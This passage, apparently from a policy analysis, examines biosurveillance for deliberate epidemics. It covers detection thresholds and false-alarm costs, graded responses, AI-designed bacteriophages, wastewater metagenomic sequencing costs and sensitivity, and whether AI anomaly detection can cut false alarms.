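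Few operators set thresholds this way. *Optimizing Biosurveillance Systems that Use Threshold-based Event Detection Methods* (Fricker and Banschbach, 2009) cites a textbook by Washburn on search and detection, which explains that the consequences of the two errors are usually too different to measure on one scale. Different officials may also face different consequences. *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) suggests that nobody wanted to shut BioWatch down, despite its obvious flaws, because someone would be blamed if an attack then occurred that it might have detected. A city health official would instead worry about being blamed for closing an airport over a harmless soil bacterium.

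### Sharing out a fixed number of false alarms

Fricker and Banschbach avoid pricing the errors. They start from the number of false alarms that staff have time to investigate, and set thresholds to give the best chance of detecting an attack within that limit. Their model is of syndromic surveillance at many hospitals, each in a different region. Software removes the effects of seasons and days of the week from each hospital's figures, and what is left follows a bell curve. An attack shifts the curve upwards at one hospital. The best threshold for place i is:

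threshold for place i = μ − ln(share of attack probability in place i) ÷ size of the shift

Here μ is a constant, the same for every place, that makes the expected number of false alarms equal the limit. If the shift is 2 standard deviations, a city five times as likely to be attacked as another should have a threshold 0.8 standard deviations lower. This is the same adjustment as in the cost model, but here it depends only on each place's share of the total. If attacks become five times as likely everywhere, the shares and thresholds do not change.

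Fricker and Banschbach applied the method to a hypothetical system covering the 200 largest American cities. They assumed that each city's share of the attack probability matched its share of the population, which gave New York 11%. *Optimizing a System of Threshold-based Sensors with Application to Biosurveillance* (Fricker, 2008) compares the result with using one threshold everywhere. When both approaches were limited to one false alarm a day across the whole system, the best thresholds had a 0.388 probability of detecting an attack, 37% higher than the common threshold's 0.283.

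Knowing more about where an attack is likely makes the method more valuable. In another of Fricker and Banschbach's examples, one of ten hospitals had 80% of the attack probability. With one false alarm a week, the best thresholds gave a detection probability of 0.378, compared with 0.117 for a common threshold. But population is a crude guide to attackers' choices, and the method monitors small places much less closely, which an informed attacker might exploit. The method can protect particular cities with little loss in overall detection probability. In the 200-city system with four false alarms a day, guaranteeing at least a 90% chance of detection in New York and Washington lowered the overall probability only from 0.583 to 0.578.

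A fixed limit on false alarms makes sense while the number of investigators is fixed, but a higher attack probability is also a reason to hire more investigators. In the 200-city example, each additional false alarm allowed per day brings less benefit than the one before.

| False alarms allowed per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detecting an attack | 0.388 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 0.583 | 0.618 |

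If a detection were worth $11.7 billion, going from one false alarm a day to two would be worth about $3.3 million a year at p = 0.3%. That is a break-even cost of about $9,000 for each of the 365 extra false alarms, rising to about $45,000 at p = 1.5%. At those costs, a health department that can investigate an alarm for $20,000 could justify more staff at the higher probability but not at the lower one. Both break-even costs are likely too high, because $11.7 billion is the value of a two-day gain and syndromic surveillance probably gains much less, but the second would still be five times the first.

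Thresholds also need careful control, because errors in setting them change the number of false alarms much more than the chance of detection. When Fricker and Banschbach let each city's threshold vary at random between 5% and 200% of its best value, false alarms rose from four a day to 62, but the average detection probability hardly changed. They also found that a system designed for one false alarm a day produced more than four when the data had moderately more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, which is a realistic worry for hospital records.

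### What false alarms cost

The least disruptive false alarm only takes up some staff time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Syndromic Surveillance* reports that New York City's health department put the cost of running its system, including routine follow-up of signals, at $150,000 a year. An investigation can still be laborious. If a hospital expects 50 patients with flu-like illness and sees 55, nobody can tell which five are extra, so staff have to look into all 55.

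False alarms add up when many places monitor many kinds of data. If each of about 3,000 American counties ran one system with a false-alarm rate of one day in a thousand, there would be about three false alarms a day nationwide. Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2008), in *Tradeoffs Driving Policy and Research Decisions in Biosurveillance*, describe a health department with one or two people responsible for surveillance. They cannot keep up if each investigation takes half a day and chance alone produces several alerts every week.

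Acting on a false alarm does far more harm than investigating it. GAO lists closed airports and shopping centres, side effects among people who take medicine they do not need, waste of the national medicine stockpile and lost credibility for health officials, but gives no dollar figures. Local health officials expected false alarms to be a bigger problem with automated detectors, which would test the air more often and so have more chances to be wrong.

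False alarms also affect the people who receive them. Fricker and Banschbach quote a researcher who said that most health monitors had "learned to ignore alarms" because their systems produced one nearly every day. Burkom and colleagues found that some monitors relied on statistical alerts while others ignored them. Several state and local officials told the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council that BioWatch was a burden, although the unreimbursed costs that could be documented were small compared with public health budgets. The complaint seemed to come mostly from doubt that the programme was useful, which had grown with every Actionable Result that took up officials' time and turned out to be harmless.

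This evidence is mostly testimony, and it does not measure how much less likely officials are to act after a run of false alarms. In the threshold model, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 1.4 raises detection from 43% to 74%, but it also raises false alarms from 5.5 a year to 31. If the extra alarms made officials 41% less likely to act in time on a real one, the system would save no more lives than at the higher threshold. This effect would lower q in the value formula.

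BioWatch's early false alarms were useful, though, because they gave cities unplanned practice in interpreting a result, contacting hospitals and talking to federal agencies. A system that had never raised an alarm would keep its credibility, but officials would have to do all this for the first time during an attack.

To guard against false alarms, health departments typically wait a day or two after a syndromic alert to see whether the numbers stay high or another source shows the same thing, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Waiting does little harm if the alarm is false, but it can do a great deal if the attack is real. In the 1997 anthrax model, starting treatment on day 3 instead of day 2 would lose $7.5 billion of the $11.7 billion that the air samplers could have saved.

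### Matching the response to the evidence

Officials can respond to an alarm in stages, rather than either ignoring it or treating a whole city. They can start with cheap steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, and move to expensive ones only as the evidence grows. Each step is worth taking if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of the step divided by the loss it would avoid in a real attack. The costs and savings in this table are invented for illustration, except for the last step's saving, which is the full $11.7 billion.

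| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if the attack is real | Chance of a real attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call hospitals and take new samples | $100,000 | $1 billion | 0.01% |
| Alert all local doctors and move medicine into position | $1 million | $2 billion | 0.05% |
| Give antibiotics to everyone who may have been exposed | $500 million | $11.7 billion | 4.3% |

With ten false alarms a year, an alarm has a 0.015% chance of being real at p = 0.3%, which justifies only the calls and new samples. At p = 1.5%, the chance is 0.075%, which also justifies alerting doctors and moving medicine. Neither is close to the 0.24% chance needed to justify mass treatment, even when the lives saved are valued at $208 billion, based on the government's official value.

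The attack probability matters more once other evidence supports the alarm. Suppose officials find traces of the agent on several more filters, a result 100 times as likely after a real attack as after a false alarm. The chance of a real attack rises to 1.5% if p is 0.3%, and to 7% if p is 1.5%. With $11.7 billion at stake, mass treatment is then justified only at the higher attack probability. A better estimate of p is therefore most useful in the middle of an investigation, when the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

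The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council described a response much like this for BioWatch. In their simulation, a positive result from one air sampler counted as a weak hit and positive results from several counted as a strong one. They noted that officials also consider the strength of the laboratory signal and any recent result in another city. Some officials said they would hesitate to take a "high-regret action" such as mass treatment without a confirmed case of disease. A weak result could still prompt officials to prepare medicine, so that treatment could begin soon after confirmation, and to contact doctors, who might then recognise an early case they would otherwise have missed.

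ESSENCE, a disease surveillance system that civilian and military health agencies use, lets staff record graded judgements alongside the software's alerts. Burkom and colleagues describe a display with two rows of symbols. The first is red or yellow, depending on how unusual the software rates the data. The second has five colours for the staff's own assessment, ranging from "for information only" through monitoring and investigating to an active response. Staff in one region can see both that the software has flagged a rise in fever and that a colleague has already explained it. But at the time of the paper, operational systems rarely included a prior probability in their calculations, so the people reading the screen had to make any allowance for a greater threat of attack themselves.

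Graded responses work only if the later evidence is independent of the first alarm. A harmless bacterium common in a city's soil could reach several samplers on the same windy day, so more positive filters would raise the odds of an attack by much less than a hundredfold. A patient with confirmed anthrax would be far more convincing, but by the time doctors confirm a case, much of the lead time from air sampling would be lost.

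## Which kinds of detection gain most if AI changes the attacks themselves?

So far p has stood for one kind of attack, and AI has changed only how often it happens. But AI may also change who attacks, where, and with which organism. A detector gains value only from the additional attacks it could detect, so multiplying p by a single number can overstate how much AI raises the value of some detectors and understate it for others.

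In the worked example, raising p from 0.3% to 1.5% a year increases the expected benefit of an $80 million air-sampling system from $17.5 million to $87.6 million. That assumes every additional attack is a large outdoor release of an agent on the list in a city with samplers. If only a quarter of the additional attacks are like that, the relevant p rises to 0.6% and the benefit to $35 million, less than half the cost. Nearly nine in ten of the additional attacks would have to be of this kind for the system to pay for itself.

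### Matching detectors to attacks

| If AI leads to | Detection that gains most | Detection that gains least |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts with known agents | Clinicians and hospital laboratories; air samplers, if the releases are large and in covered cities | Traveller testing |
| Altered or novel agents | Metagenomic sequencing; clinicians who notice severe illness that tests cannot explain | Air samplers and other tests for a fixed list |
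| Contagious agents | Wastewater sequencing, traveller swabs, clinicians | Air samplers |
| Attacks outside large cities | Clinicians and hospital laboratories; syndromic surveillance | Air samplers; wastewater networks built around large treatment plants |

An air sampler can detect an attack only while the cloud is passing. If the disease is contagious, other detection methods get a new chance every day, because more people fall ill, see doctors and shed the organism into sewers. Where the release happens also matters less, since infected people travel to cities that have monitoring. With a disease that does not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, a town without samplers has to rely on its own doctors.

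The size of an attack and the organism used both depend on who the attacker is. If AI mainly helps novices, many attempts may fail or make only a few people ill. Clinicians would be most likely to notice these, as they did with the anthrax letters. If AI mainly helps trained biologists or governments, large releases and unusual organisms become more of a concern. There is little evidence about which group AI would help most. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five recent cases in which people hid their countries while asking Anthropic's Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases, all from one company, suggest that some people are interested, but they don't show which group would gain most.

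Detection by clinicians gains value in all four rows because clinicians can notice illness wherever it occurs and whatever causes it. They are therefore the safest choice for a government that can't predict how attacks will change. Their drawback, which AI does not change, is that they can't detect an attack until someone is ill.

### Why tests for a fixed list lose value

BioWatch's tests detect only a short list of organisms, so a negative result is no evidence that other organisms are absent, however much of them is on the filter.

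Suppose 80% of attackers would use a listed agent and the system catches half of those attacks, so that q is 0.4. If AI gives attackers a wider choice of agents and the share using a listed one falls to 40%, q falls to 0.2 and the break-even probability doubles, from 1.7% to 3.4%. Even if attacks also became five times as common, the system's expected benefit would be only two and a half times as large. If the attacks with unlisted agents were in addition to those that would have happened anyway, the samplers' value would not change.

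Adding organisms to the list helps only with those somebody has thought of, and it causes more false alarms. If every test has the same false-alarm rate, a list of 20 organisms produces about four times as many false alarms as a list of five. Even one test can cause many false alarms, as BioWatch's tularemia test did.

Fixed lists can also miss familiar diseases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes wastewater data on COVID-19, influenza A, avian influenza A (H5), respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), measles and monkeypox. A well-known virus outside that list would not appear in the published data.

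Hospitals can cheaply look for signs of a new disease by paying attention to negative results from tests they already run. If many severely ill people in one area test negative for all the usual causes, the cause may be something new. The National Academies note that this happened in the 2009 influenza pandemic and again in Wuhan, where standard tests could not explain patients' pneumonia. This method works only after several people are seriously ill.

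### What the AI-designed viruses showed

In August 2026 *Science* published the first complete virus genomes designed by AI that worked in the laboratory. King, Driscoll and colleagues, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used a well-studied natural bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) as the template. According to Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, their two models had learned from the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages and produced nearly 300 designs. Sixteen worked, and they could kill strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the template. One of the 16 had a working protein only distantly related to the template's, so the models had done more than make small changes to a natural virus.

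The aim was medical, since a mixture of bacteriophages might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Rao (2026) reported in *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus* that by the end of October researchers had treated a person with an AI-designed bacteriophage.

None of this involved a virus that infects people. The developers had deliberately left the genomes of human viruses out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised this safeguard in a commentary that Kovac quotes, but warned that others might partly undo it. They considered it an open question how easy that would be. The experiment is also weak evidence of what novices could do, because experts chose the template, made the viruses and tested them.

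Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, argues that known viruses remain the main threat. He thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent entirely new ones or remove the need for laboratory supplies. He expects the teams required to keep shrinking, because AI has greatly increased the share of designs that work. For one kind of designed protein, that share rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. He concludes that the best defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, was more alarmed by the experiment and called for layered defences while there is still time.

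Kaelber's view seems the better guide to the next few years. All the working designs came from a natural template, and nobody has shown that the method would work for human viruses, which infect a far more complicated host. But his argument gives only limited support to air samplers, because a virus known to science may not be on a detector's list. And if the main danger is a known virus with new properties, a test that only identifies the virus may not show that it has changed.

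Sequencing can distinguish between strains of a known virus. In November 2025, SecureBio's wastewater programme found mumps virus downstream of an international airport. The virus did not match circulating strains but exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it had probably come from a recently vaccinated traveller (SecureBio, 2026). An ordinary test would have shown only that mumps was present. Pathogen-agnostic surveillance is therefore useful even if no attacker creates a new organism.

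### RAND's comparison of three strategies

Metagenomic sequencing is too expensive to use on everyone, so a surveillance system has to decide whom or what to sequence. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, modelled three ways to decide. In the syndromic strategy, sequencing begins after people report symptoms. In the wearable strategy, it begins after the devices people wear detect physical changes that suggest infection. The environmental strategy samples the surroundings continuously and intensifies sampling when outside reports suggest an outbreak.

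The researchers simulated a simplified deployed military population that already had standard diagnostic tests and could investigate outbreaks. They first gave the disease the characteristics of the original COVID-19 virus, then varied the disease and the performance of the technology.

With the COVID-like disease, environmental sampling improved detection most, followed by wearables. Both lost much of their advantage over the syndromic strategy when the disease spread very easily, when few infections were asymptomatic, or when people became infectious soon after catching it. Environmental sampling is most useful while an infection is spreading among people who feel well. If nearly everyone who catches a disease soon falls ill, waiting for symptoms loses little time.

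The ranking may not carry over to a civilian population. Commanders can require soldiers to wear a device and report its readings, which a city health department cannot do. BlueDot Impact's *Prepare wearables as stopgap diagnostics for the next pandemic* says that 30% to 40% of Americans already have wearables, but nobody runs a system that uses them to detect outbreaks. Demarsh and colleagues also treated the strategies as alternatives, although they expected a real system to combine them. They were so uncertain about how well sequencing would perform in practice that they recommended a limited deployment to measure it, and such a pilot could be worth its cost.

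The model is also limited to contagious diseases. After an airborne anthrax release, wastewater monitoring and wearables would have to detect cases in the few days between exposure and illness, and the model does not estimate how well that would work.

### What wastewater sequencing can detect, and for how much

Sequencing wastewater is the most developed form of environmental sequencing. The best estimates of its sensitivity come from Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, published in *The Lancet Microbe*. They calculated what share of the genetic fragments in each of 481 samples from four earlier studies came from any of 11 human viruses. They then compared these shares with health records to estimate how much of a virus appears in sewage when a given share of the population is infected.

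When 1% of people caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus supplied about one in 4 million of the genetic fragments in sewage in one study and one in 2.6 billion in another. The researchers suspected that the difference was largely due to differences in sewers and laboratory methods. They counted a virus as detected once a laboratory had read 100 of its fragments, and calculated the yearly cost of reading enough sewage to reach that number at a single site.

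| Type of virus and method | Yearly cost to detect it before 1% of people have been infected | Yearly cost to detect it before 0.01% have |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, reading everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, with an enrichment panel | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

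Norovirus causes stomach illness and spreads through faeces, so sewage contains far more of it than of a respiratory virus. An enrichment panel is a set of probes that pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. In the two studies that used a panel, it covered about 40 respiratory viruses and reduced the cost of detecting a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 at 0.01% by a factor of more than 20.

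However, the panel targets a fixed list of viruses, and results for viruses not on the list were inconsistent. After adjusting for infection rates, the researchers found that the panel made one type of norovirus five times rarer in one study's data and 25 times more common in the other's. They warned that panels might make unknown viruses harder to detect. A health department worried about unfamiliar agents therefore has to pay to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, even though a panel gives the cheapest early warning of a respiratory virus.

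Several of these researchers work on SecureBio's wastewater programme, so they have an interest in the method succeeding. Their estimates are still not very favourable to it, and the upper end of the range gives reason to doubt that the programme could detect a new respiratory virus cheaply. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* says the group has since applied the same approach to influenza and to pooled nasal swabs.

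Nasal swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus than sewage does, but each swab covers only one person. Kaufman and Rice (2024), in *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, compared the two for detecting a recognisably engineered version of a known virus on a budget of about $1 million a year. If the virus was about as abundant in sewage as the COVID-19 virus, daily swab sequencing was about twice as sensitive as weekly wastewater sequencing, so roughly half as many people would be infected before it raised an alarm. Wastewater sequencing did worse if the virus behaved like influenza, which they estimated is about a quarter as abundant in sewage. They asked readers not to take the results too seriously, because they knew many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten.

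### From a network to a national system

SecureBio and its partners already run a large network called CASPER, the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples collected from December 2023 to December 2025 at 27 sites in nine states. The sewers at those sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population, while BioWatch covers roughly a third. The laboratories typically read about a billion pairs of fragments per sample.

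SecureBio reported in March 2026 that it had used the network to find measles in sewage from an area of more than a million people when only one person there was known to have it, and had detected measles 21 times since. It acknowledged not knowing how many other cases it had missed, so these detections do not establish how sensitive the network is. Measles may also be easier to find in sewage than an unknown virus, because analysts know what to look for.

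There is also some evidence that CASPER can detect engineered organisms. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, CASPER's software looks for genetic fragments with signs of engineering, and once flagged a harmless altered virus that came from vaccine development work at one of the monitored sites. Detecting a real engineered virus in sewage is better evidence than a simulation, but a single success cannot show how often the software would miss one.

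Speed is a weakness. The network's fastest result up to March 2026 took seven days from collecting a sample to notifying local health officials. SecureBio thinks it can reduce this to five days, and eventually to three with much more funding.

In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes a federal system costing up to $100 million a year, not much more than BioWatch's current budget of about $89 million. CDC would spend $80 million of it on three programmes. Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports would cost $44 million, and testing wastewater from aircraft at six airports would cost $10 million. The other $26 million would pay for sequencing respiratory samples from patients who test negative for known diseases. Similar negative results helped reveal the new virus in Wuhan.

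In simulations, the swabs would detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers, and aircraft wastewater would detect it before it had infected 0.04%. Grimm relied on government cost estimates and the group's own simulations, so the actual price could be higher and the sensitivity lower. About two-thirds of the $80 million would go to monitoring air travellers, which suits an infection arriving from abroad. After a release inside the United States, the patient samples would probably be more useful at first.

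### Does early warning help against a fast-spreading disease?

Some people who work on pandemic prevention doubt that better detection gains much time against the most contagious diseases. If a disease spreads quickly and makes people seriously ill, hospitals will soon fill with unusual cases and doctors will notice without any special system. Sewage monitoring also doesn't show who is ill or how badly. Officials have to find that out before they will close schools or ask people to stay at home, and doctors may have found the outbreak by then.

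A simple calculation shows the strength of this argument. Suppose a new disease spreads in a city of a million people. A wastewater laboratory takes the sample that reveals the outbreak when 100 people (0.01% of the city) have been infected, and reports the result seven days later. Without the laboratory, doctors recognise the outbreak ten days after the thousandth infection, when enough of those people have reached hospital to raise suspicion. In either case, measures to slow the disease take effect 14 days after the alarm. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that infections keep doubling at the same rate until then.

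| Time for infections to double | Warning gained from wastewater | People infected when measures take effect, with wastewater | People infected, with doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 23 days | 1,100 | 16,000 |
| 3 days | 13 days | 12,800 | 256,000 |
| 1.5 days | 8 days | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |

The faster the disease spreads, the less warning the city gains. At the fastest rate, eight days of warning make almost no difference, because the response is too slow whichever alarm triggers it. Wastewater monitoring would have even less of an advantage if the disease also made people ill sooner, since doctors would then detect it in less than ten days. This fits RAND's finding that the advantage of environmental sampling shrinks when a disease is highly transmissible.

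However, each day gained matters more when a disease spreads faster. One day's delay increases infections by 12% if they double every six days, but by 59% if they double every day and a half. A city that can act quickly therefore benefits greatly from a short warning. If measures took effect seven days after the alarm instead of 14, the fastest disease in the table would have infected about 65,000 people with wastewater sequencing, compared with nearly everyone without it. Cutting the laboratory's delay from seven days to three, while keeping the 14-day response, would reduce the number infected to about 258,000.

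Another reply to the sceptics is that once a laboratory has read part of a new virus's genome, scientists can design a cheap test to find infected people. This reduces the disadvantage of having no patient, provided health officials have arranged in advance who will make and distribute the test. A detector that caught only 30% of epidemics could also be worth buying if it were cheap enough.

The advantage of early detection is clearest for diseases that spread before people feel ill. HIV circulated for decades before doctors recognised AIDS, because years can pass between infection and serious symptoms. Even alert hospitals could not have given early warning of that epidemic. Nobody knows how likely a deliberate epidemic is to spread this way, so it is hard to say how much weight this advantage deserves.

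The experience of 2020 supports the sceptics on one point, that a sequencing network could easily waste the time it gains if there is no plan for acting on its results. Chinese scientists had identified the new coronavirus by 7 January, but the authorities did not close off Wuhan until 23 January. That 16-day delay is longer than all the warning gained in the table when infections double every three days.

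### Systems that are useful without an attack

A detector that helps with ordinary disease has a benefit every year, whether or not anyone attacks. Adding that everyday benefit to the value formula gives:

p* = (running cost + false alarms × cost of each − everyday benefit) ÷ (q × preventable loss)

With everyday benefits worth $60 million a year, the $80 million system in the worked example would break even at an attack probability of 0.34% instead of 1.4%. If those benefits were worth $80 million or more, the system would be worth having even if the attack probability were zero, so officials could buy it without settling how much AI has changed the risk.

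Wastewater sequencing has benefits of this kind. Justen and colleagues found that CASPER's data followed trends in COVID-19, influenza A and RSV from other tests, and tracked new variants of norovirus and the COVID-19 virus. Lungfish (2026), a wastewater sequencing group, passes its results to health departments and maintains five public dashboards, including one that tracks variants of the COVID-19 virus, which can help predict how well vaccines will work. BioWatch provides little benefit in an ordinary year, because it tests its filters only for organisms that an attacker might use.

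Nobody seems to have put a reliable dollar value on these everyday uses. Their value is easy to overestimate because cheaper tests already measure influenza and COVID-19 in sewage, so only what sequencing adds should count, such as detecting variants and unexpected viruses. Regular use also gives laboratories and health departments practice, as BioWatch's early false alarms did, but with real disease.

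Natural pandemics could be a much larger source of value. Nascimento de Lima, Lim and colleagues modelled a new pandemic similar to COVID-19 in *The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response* (2024). They estimated that environmental surveillance would reduce first-year deaths from 149 to 132 per 100,000 people, with a net benefit of $1,620 per person. That is about $550 billion per pandemic for the whole US population. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance of starting in any year, the average benefit would be $5.5 billion a year, or 55 times the cost of Grimm's proposal. The proposed system might give much less warning than the modelled one, and officials might respond badly, but it would still be worth its cost if it achieved a fiftieth of that benefit.

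The system's value is also less sensitive to AI if it works against natural pandemics too. Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic is 0.15% now and would be 1.0% with strong AI assistance. With those estimates, a system that worked only against deliberate epidemics would become almost seven times as valuable. If it were equally useful against natural pandemics, and these had a 1% yearly probability, the total probability would rise from 1.15% to 2.0%, and the system's value would rise by about three-quarters. AI would still add to the value of a system already worth funding, but an error in estimating AI's effect would be much less likely to change the decision to fund it.

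## Can AI-enabled anomaly detection reduce false alarms enough to matter?

AI software improves a detection system if it helps the system catch more attacks without raising more false alarms, or catch as many attacks with fewer false alarms. Recent tests have found both kinds of improvement, along with large reductions in the time people spend sorting through alarms. But false alarms did not fall nearly enough in any of these tests for officials to trust a single alarm without other evidence.

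### How large a reduction would matter?

At p = 0.3% a year, the system in the worked example raises an average of 0.0015 real alarms and ten false ones a year. For one alarm in ten to be real, it can raise only nine false alarms for every real one, or 9 × 0.0015 = 0.0135 a year. That is one false alarm every 74 years, so the false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 740.

One in ten is a demanding target, and officials can act usefully on much weaker alarms. The table shows how rare false alarms would have to be for a single alarm to justify each of the graded responses in the earlier example.

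| Response to a single alarm | Share of alarms that must be real | Most false alarms a year if p = 0.3% | Most false alarms a year if p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert doctors and move medicine | 0.05% | 3 | 15 |
| Mass treatment, using the official value of life | 0.24% | 0.6 | 3 |
| Mass treatment, using lost earnings | 4.3% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| (Target of one real alarm in ten) | 10% | 0.0135 | 0.0675 |

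Cutting false alarms tenfold, to one a year, would therefore matter. It would justify alerting doctors after every alarm if p were 0.3%, and mass treatment if p were 1.5% and officials used the government's value of life.

These figures assume that the system still detects half of all attacks, so raising the alarm threshold is not enough. In the earlier bell-curve model, a threshold of 2.0 detects half of attacks and gives 8.3 false alarms a year. Raising it to about 4.0 would cut false alarms to 0.0135 a year but would also cut detection to 2.5% of attacks, so false alarms would still outnumber real ones by about 180 to 1. To reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, software has to find a measurement that separates attacks more clearly from ordinary days.

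### Combining sources of data

One way to do this is to add several sources together. Suppose software has four daily readings, perhaps from clinics, pharmacies, sewers and air samplers, and an attack raises each by 2 standard deviations. The total then rises by 8. If the sources vary independently on ordinary days, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only 2. The attack therefore shifts the total by 4 of its own standard deviations. For n such sources:

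shift of the total = 2 × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here r is the correlation between any two sources on ordinary days. It is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together. Throughout the table, the threshold is set to detect half of attacks.

| Number of sources | False alarms a year if r = 0 | False alarms a year if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.68 |
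| Unlimited | Close to 0 | 0.048 |

Four independent sources would just meet the target of 0.0135. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, no number of sources could meet it, because shared errors do not cancel out. A bad influenza season, for example, raises clinic visits, medicine sales and web searches together. A new source therefore helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the existing sources. For instance, a harmless soil bacterium may set off an air sampler without sending anyone to hospital.

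Raising an alarm only when two detectors agree is simpler than adding their readings, but less effective. If each detects half of attacks and has ten false alarms a year, and their errors are independent, they will raise a false alarm on the same day only 0.27 times a year. But they will both detect only a quarter of attacks. Adding the readings avoids much of this loss, because a strong signal from one detector can make up for a weak signal from the other.

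Real systems would probably perform worse than the table shows. An air sampler might respond on the day of an attack and clinics several days later, so waiting for both would shorten the warning. Hospital data may also contain more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, which would add false alarms, as Fricker and Banschbach found.

### Clinic records, surveys and web searches

Results on COVID-19 data show that combining sources helps but still falls short of the target. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) used 12 daily sources, including hospital admissions, doctor visits, Facebook surveys and Google searches. Its software, LRTrend, estimates how fast the numbers from each source are growing and how unusual that growth is, then combines these estimates into one test.

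The researchers identified 488 sustained rises in COVID-19 across 152 American hospital regions from January 2021 to June 2022, then checked how many the software would have found at the time. They set every version to a 5% false-positive rate to make the comparisons fair.

Examining three weeks of data at a time, the software detected 80% to 95% of the rises within two weeks from each of the three strongest sources. It detected 30% to 50% from moderately good sources, such as doctor visits, and usually less than 20% from the weakest, more than a month late. Combining the weak sources improved detection by an average of 50%, while combining the strong ones improved it by only 2%. The strong sources' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same three sources to decide when the rises occurred.

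Sharing information between regions often improved detection by another 10% to 20%, but only when the software had learned from past data which regions behaved alike. Averaging data across regions linked by commuting or distance made detection worse. There were also shared errors. For example, symptom surveys could not easily distinguish COVID-19 from other respiratory viruses circulating at the same time.

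A 5% false-positive rate is far too high for detecting attacks. If it means a false signal on 5% of days without an outbreak, a region with no outbreaks would have false alarms on about 18 days a year. A two-week delay can be acceptable during a months-long pandemic wave, but it would be far too long after an anthrax release.

Papers also measure false alarms in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *DESA* (2025) describes software that detects epidemics from school absences. An alert counts as true if it comes in the 14 days before a reference date for that year's epidemic. A year with n false alerts has a false-alarm rate of n/(n + 1). A rate of 50% therefore means one false alert in the school year, far fewer than a 5% daily rate would produce. This scoring works because schools have an epidemic nearly every year, but a system for detecting attacks has no such yearly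 event to score against.

Some hospital alerts have passed the target of one real alarm in ten. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) tested software that flags unusual decisions or events in patients' care, using past records. The share of correct alerts ranged from 25% for the weakest to 66% for stronger ones, compared with 1% to 14% in some earlier clinical monitoring systems. But problems with patient care happen every day, unlike attacks, so even a mediocre alert has a reasonable chance of being right.

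### Language models and outbreak reports

Language models are well suited to extracting the disease, place and number of cases from large numbers of reports. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph extracted from the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* (2025) used them to turn official outbreak reports into a database of linked facts. *ARIES* (2026) assigns outbreak monitoring to a group of AI agents. After an attack, such tools could speed up the official response by bringing reports to officials' attention sooner, but they would not help in the days before anyone falls ill, or until someone notices the illness and writes about it.

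EpiGuard, a recent example from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, issues its own warnings (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, *EpiGuard*, 2026). It collects official figures on more than 50 diseases. If a disease has a long record, the system tries more than 30 forecasting models on the latest weeks and uses the one with the smallest error. If there is little or no record, a language model reads official information and chooses the warning level. EpiGuard's forecasts were better than those of the strongest competing systems by 9.68% on published data from the Chinese disease control agency and by 14.04% on data from the American one.

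A more accurate forecast does not necessarily reduce false alarms, because their number also depends on the rule for issuing a warning. EpiGuard gives its highest warning level, "critical", when the latest figure is in the top 10% of past figures or when the forecast exceeds the past maximum. If the future resembles the past, the top-10% rule alone will rate each disease critical for about five weeks a year. Across 50 diseases in one country, that is about 260 critical readings a year. Many would be ordinary seasonal peaks, which hospitals want to know about, but the rule is not designed to pick out an attack.

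### Models trained on genetic sequences

Sequencing produces far more data than people could read, so software has to find anything unfamiliar. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents a model trained on 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code, mainly from wastewater. Like a language model, it predicts each piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. If it predicts a sequence poorly, that sequence is unlike those it was trained on.

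To test this, the developers took 5,000 fragments from wastewater and compared them with the same number of human, mouse and random sequences. The model's F1 scores, which combine the share of unusual sequences found with the share of flags that are correct, were between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. Most of the unusual sequences scored well above the alarm threshold, so the errors were probably false alarms, which would mean the model flagged roughly 10% to 20% of the wastewater fragments.

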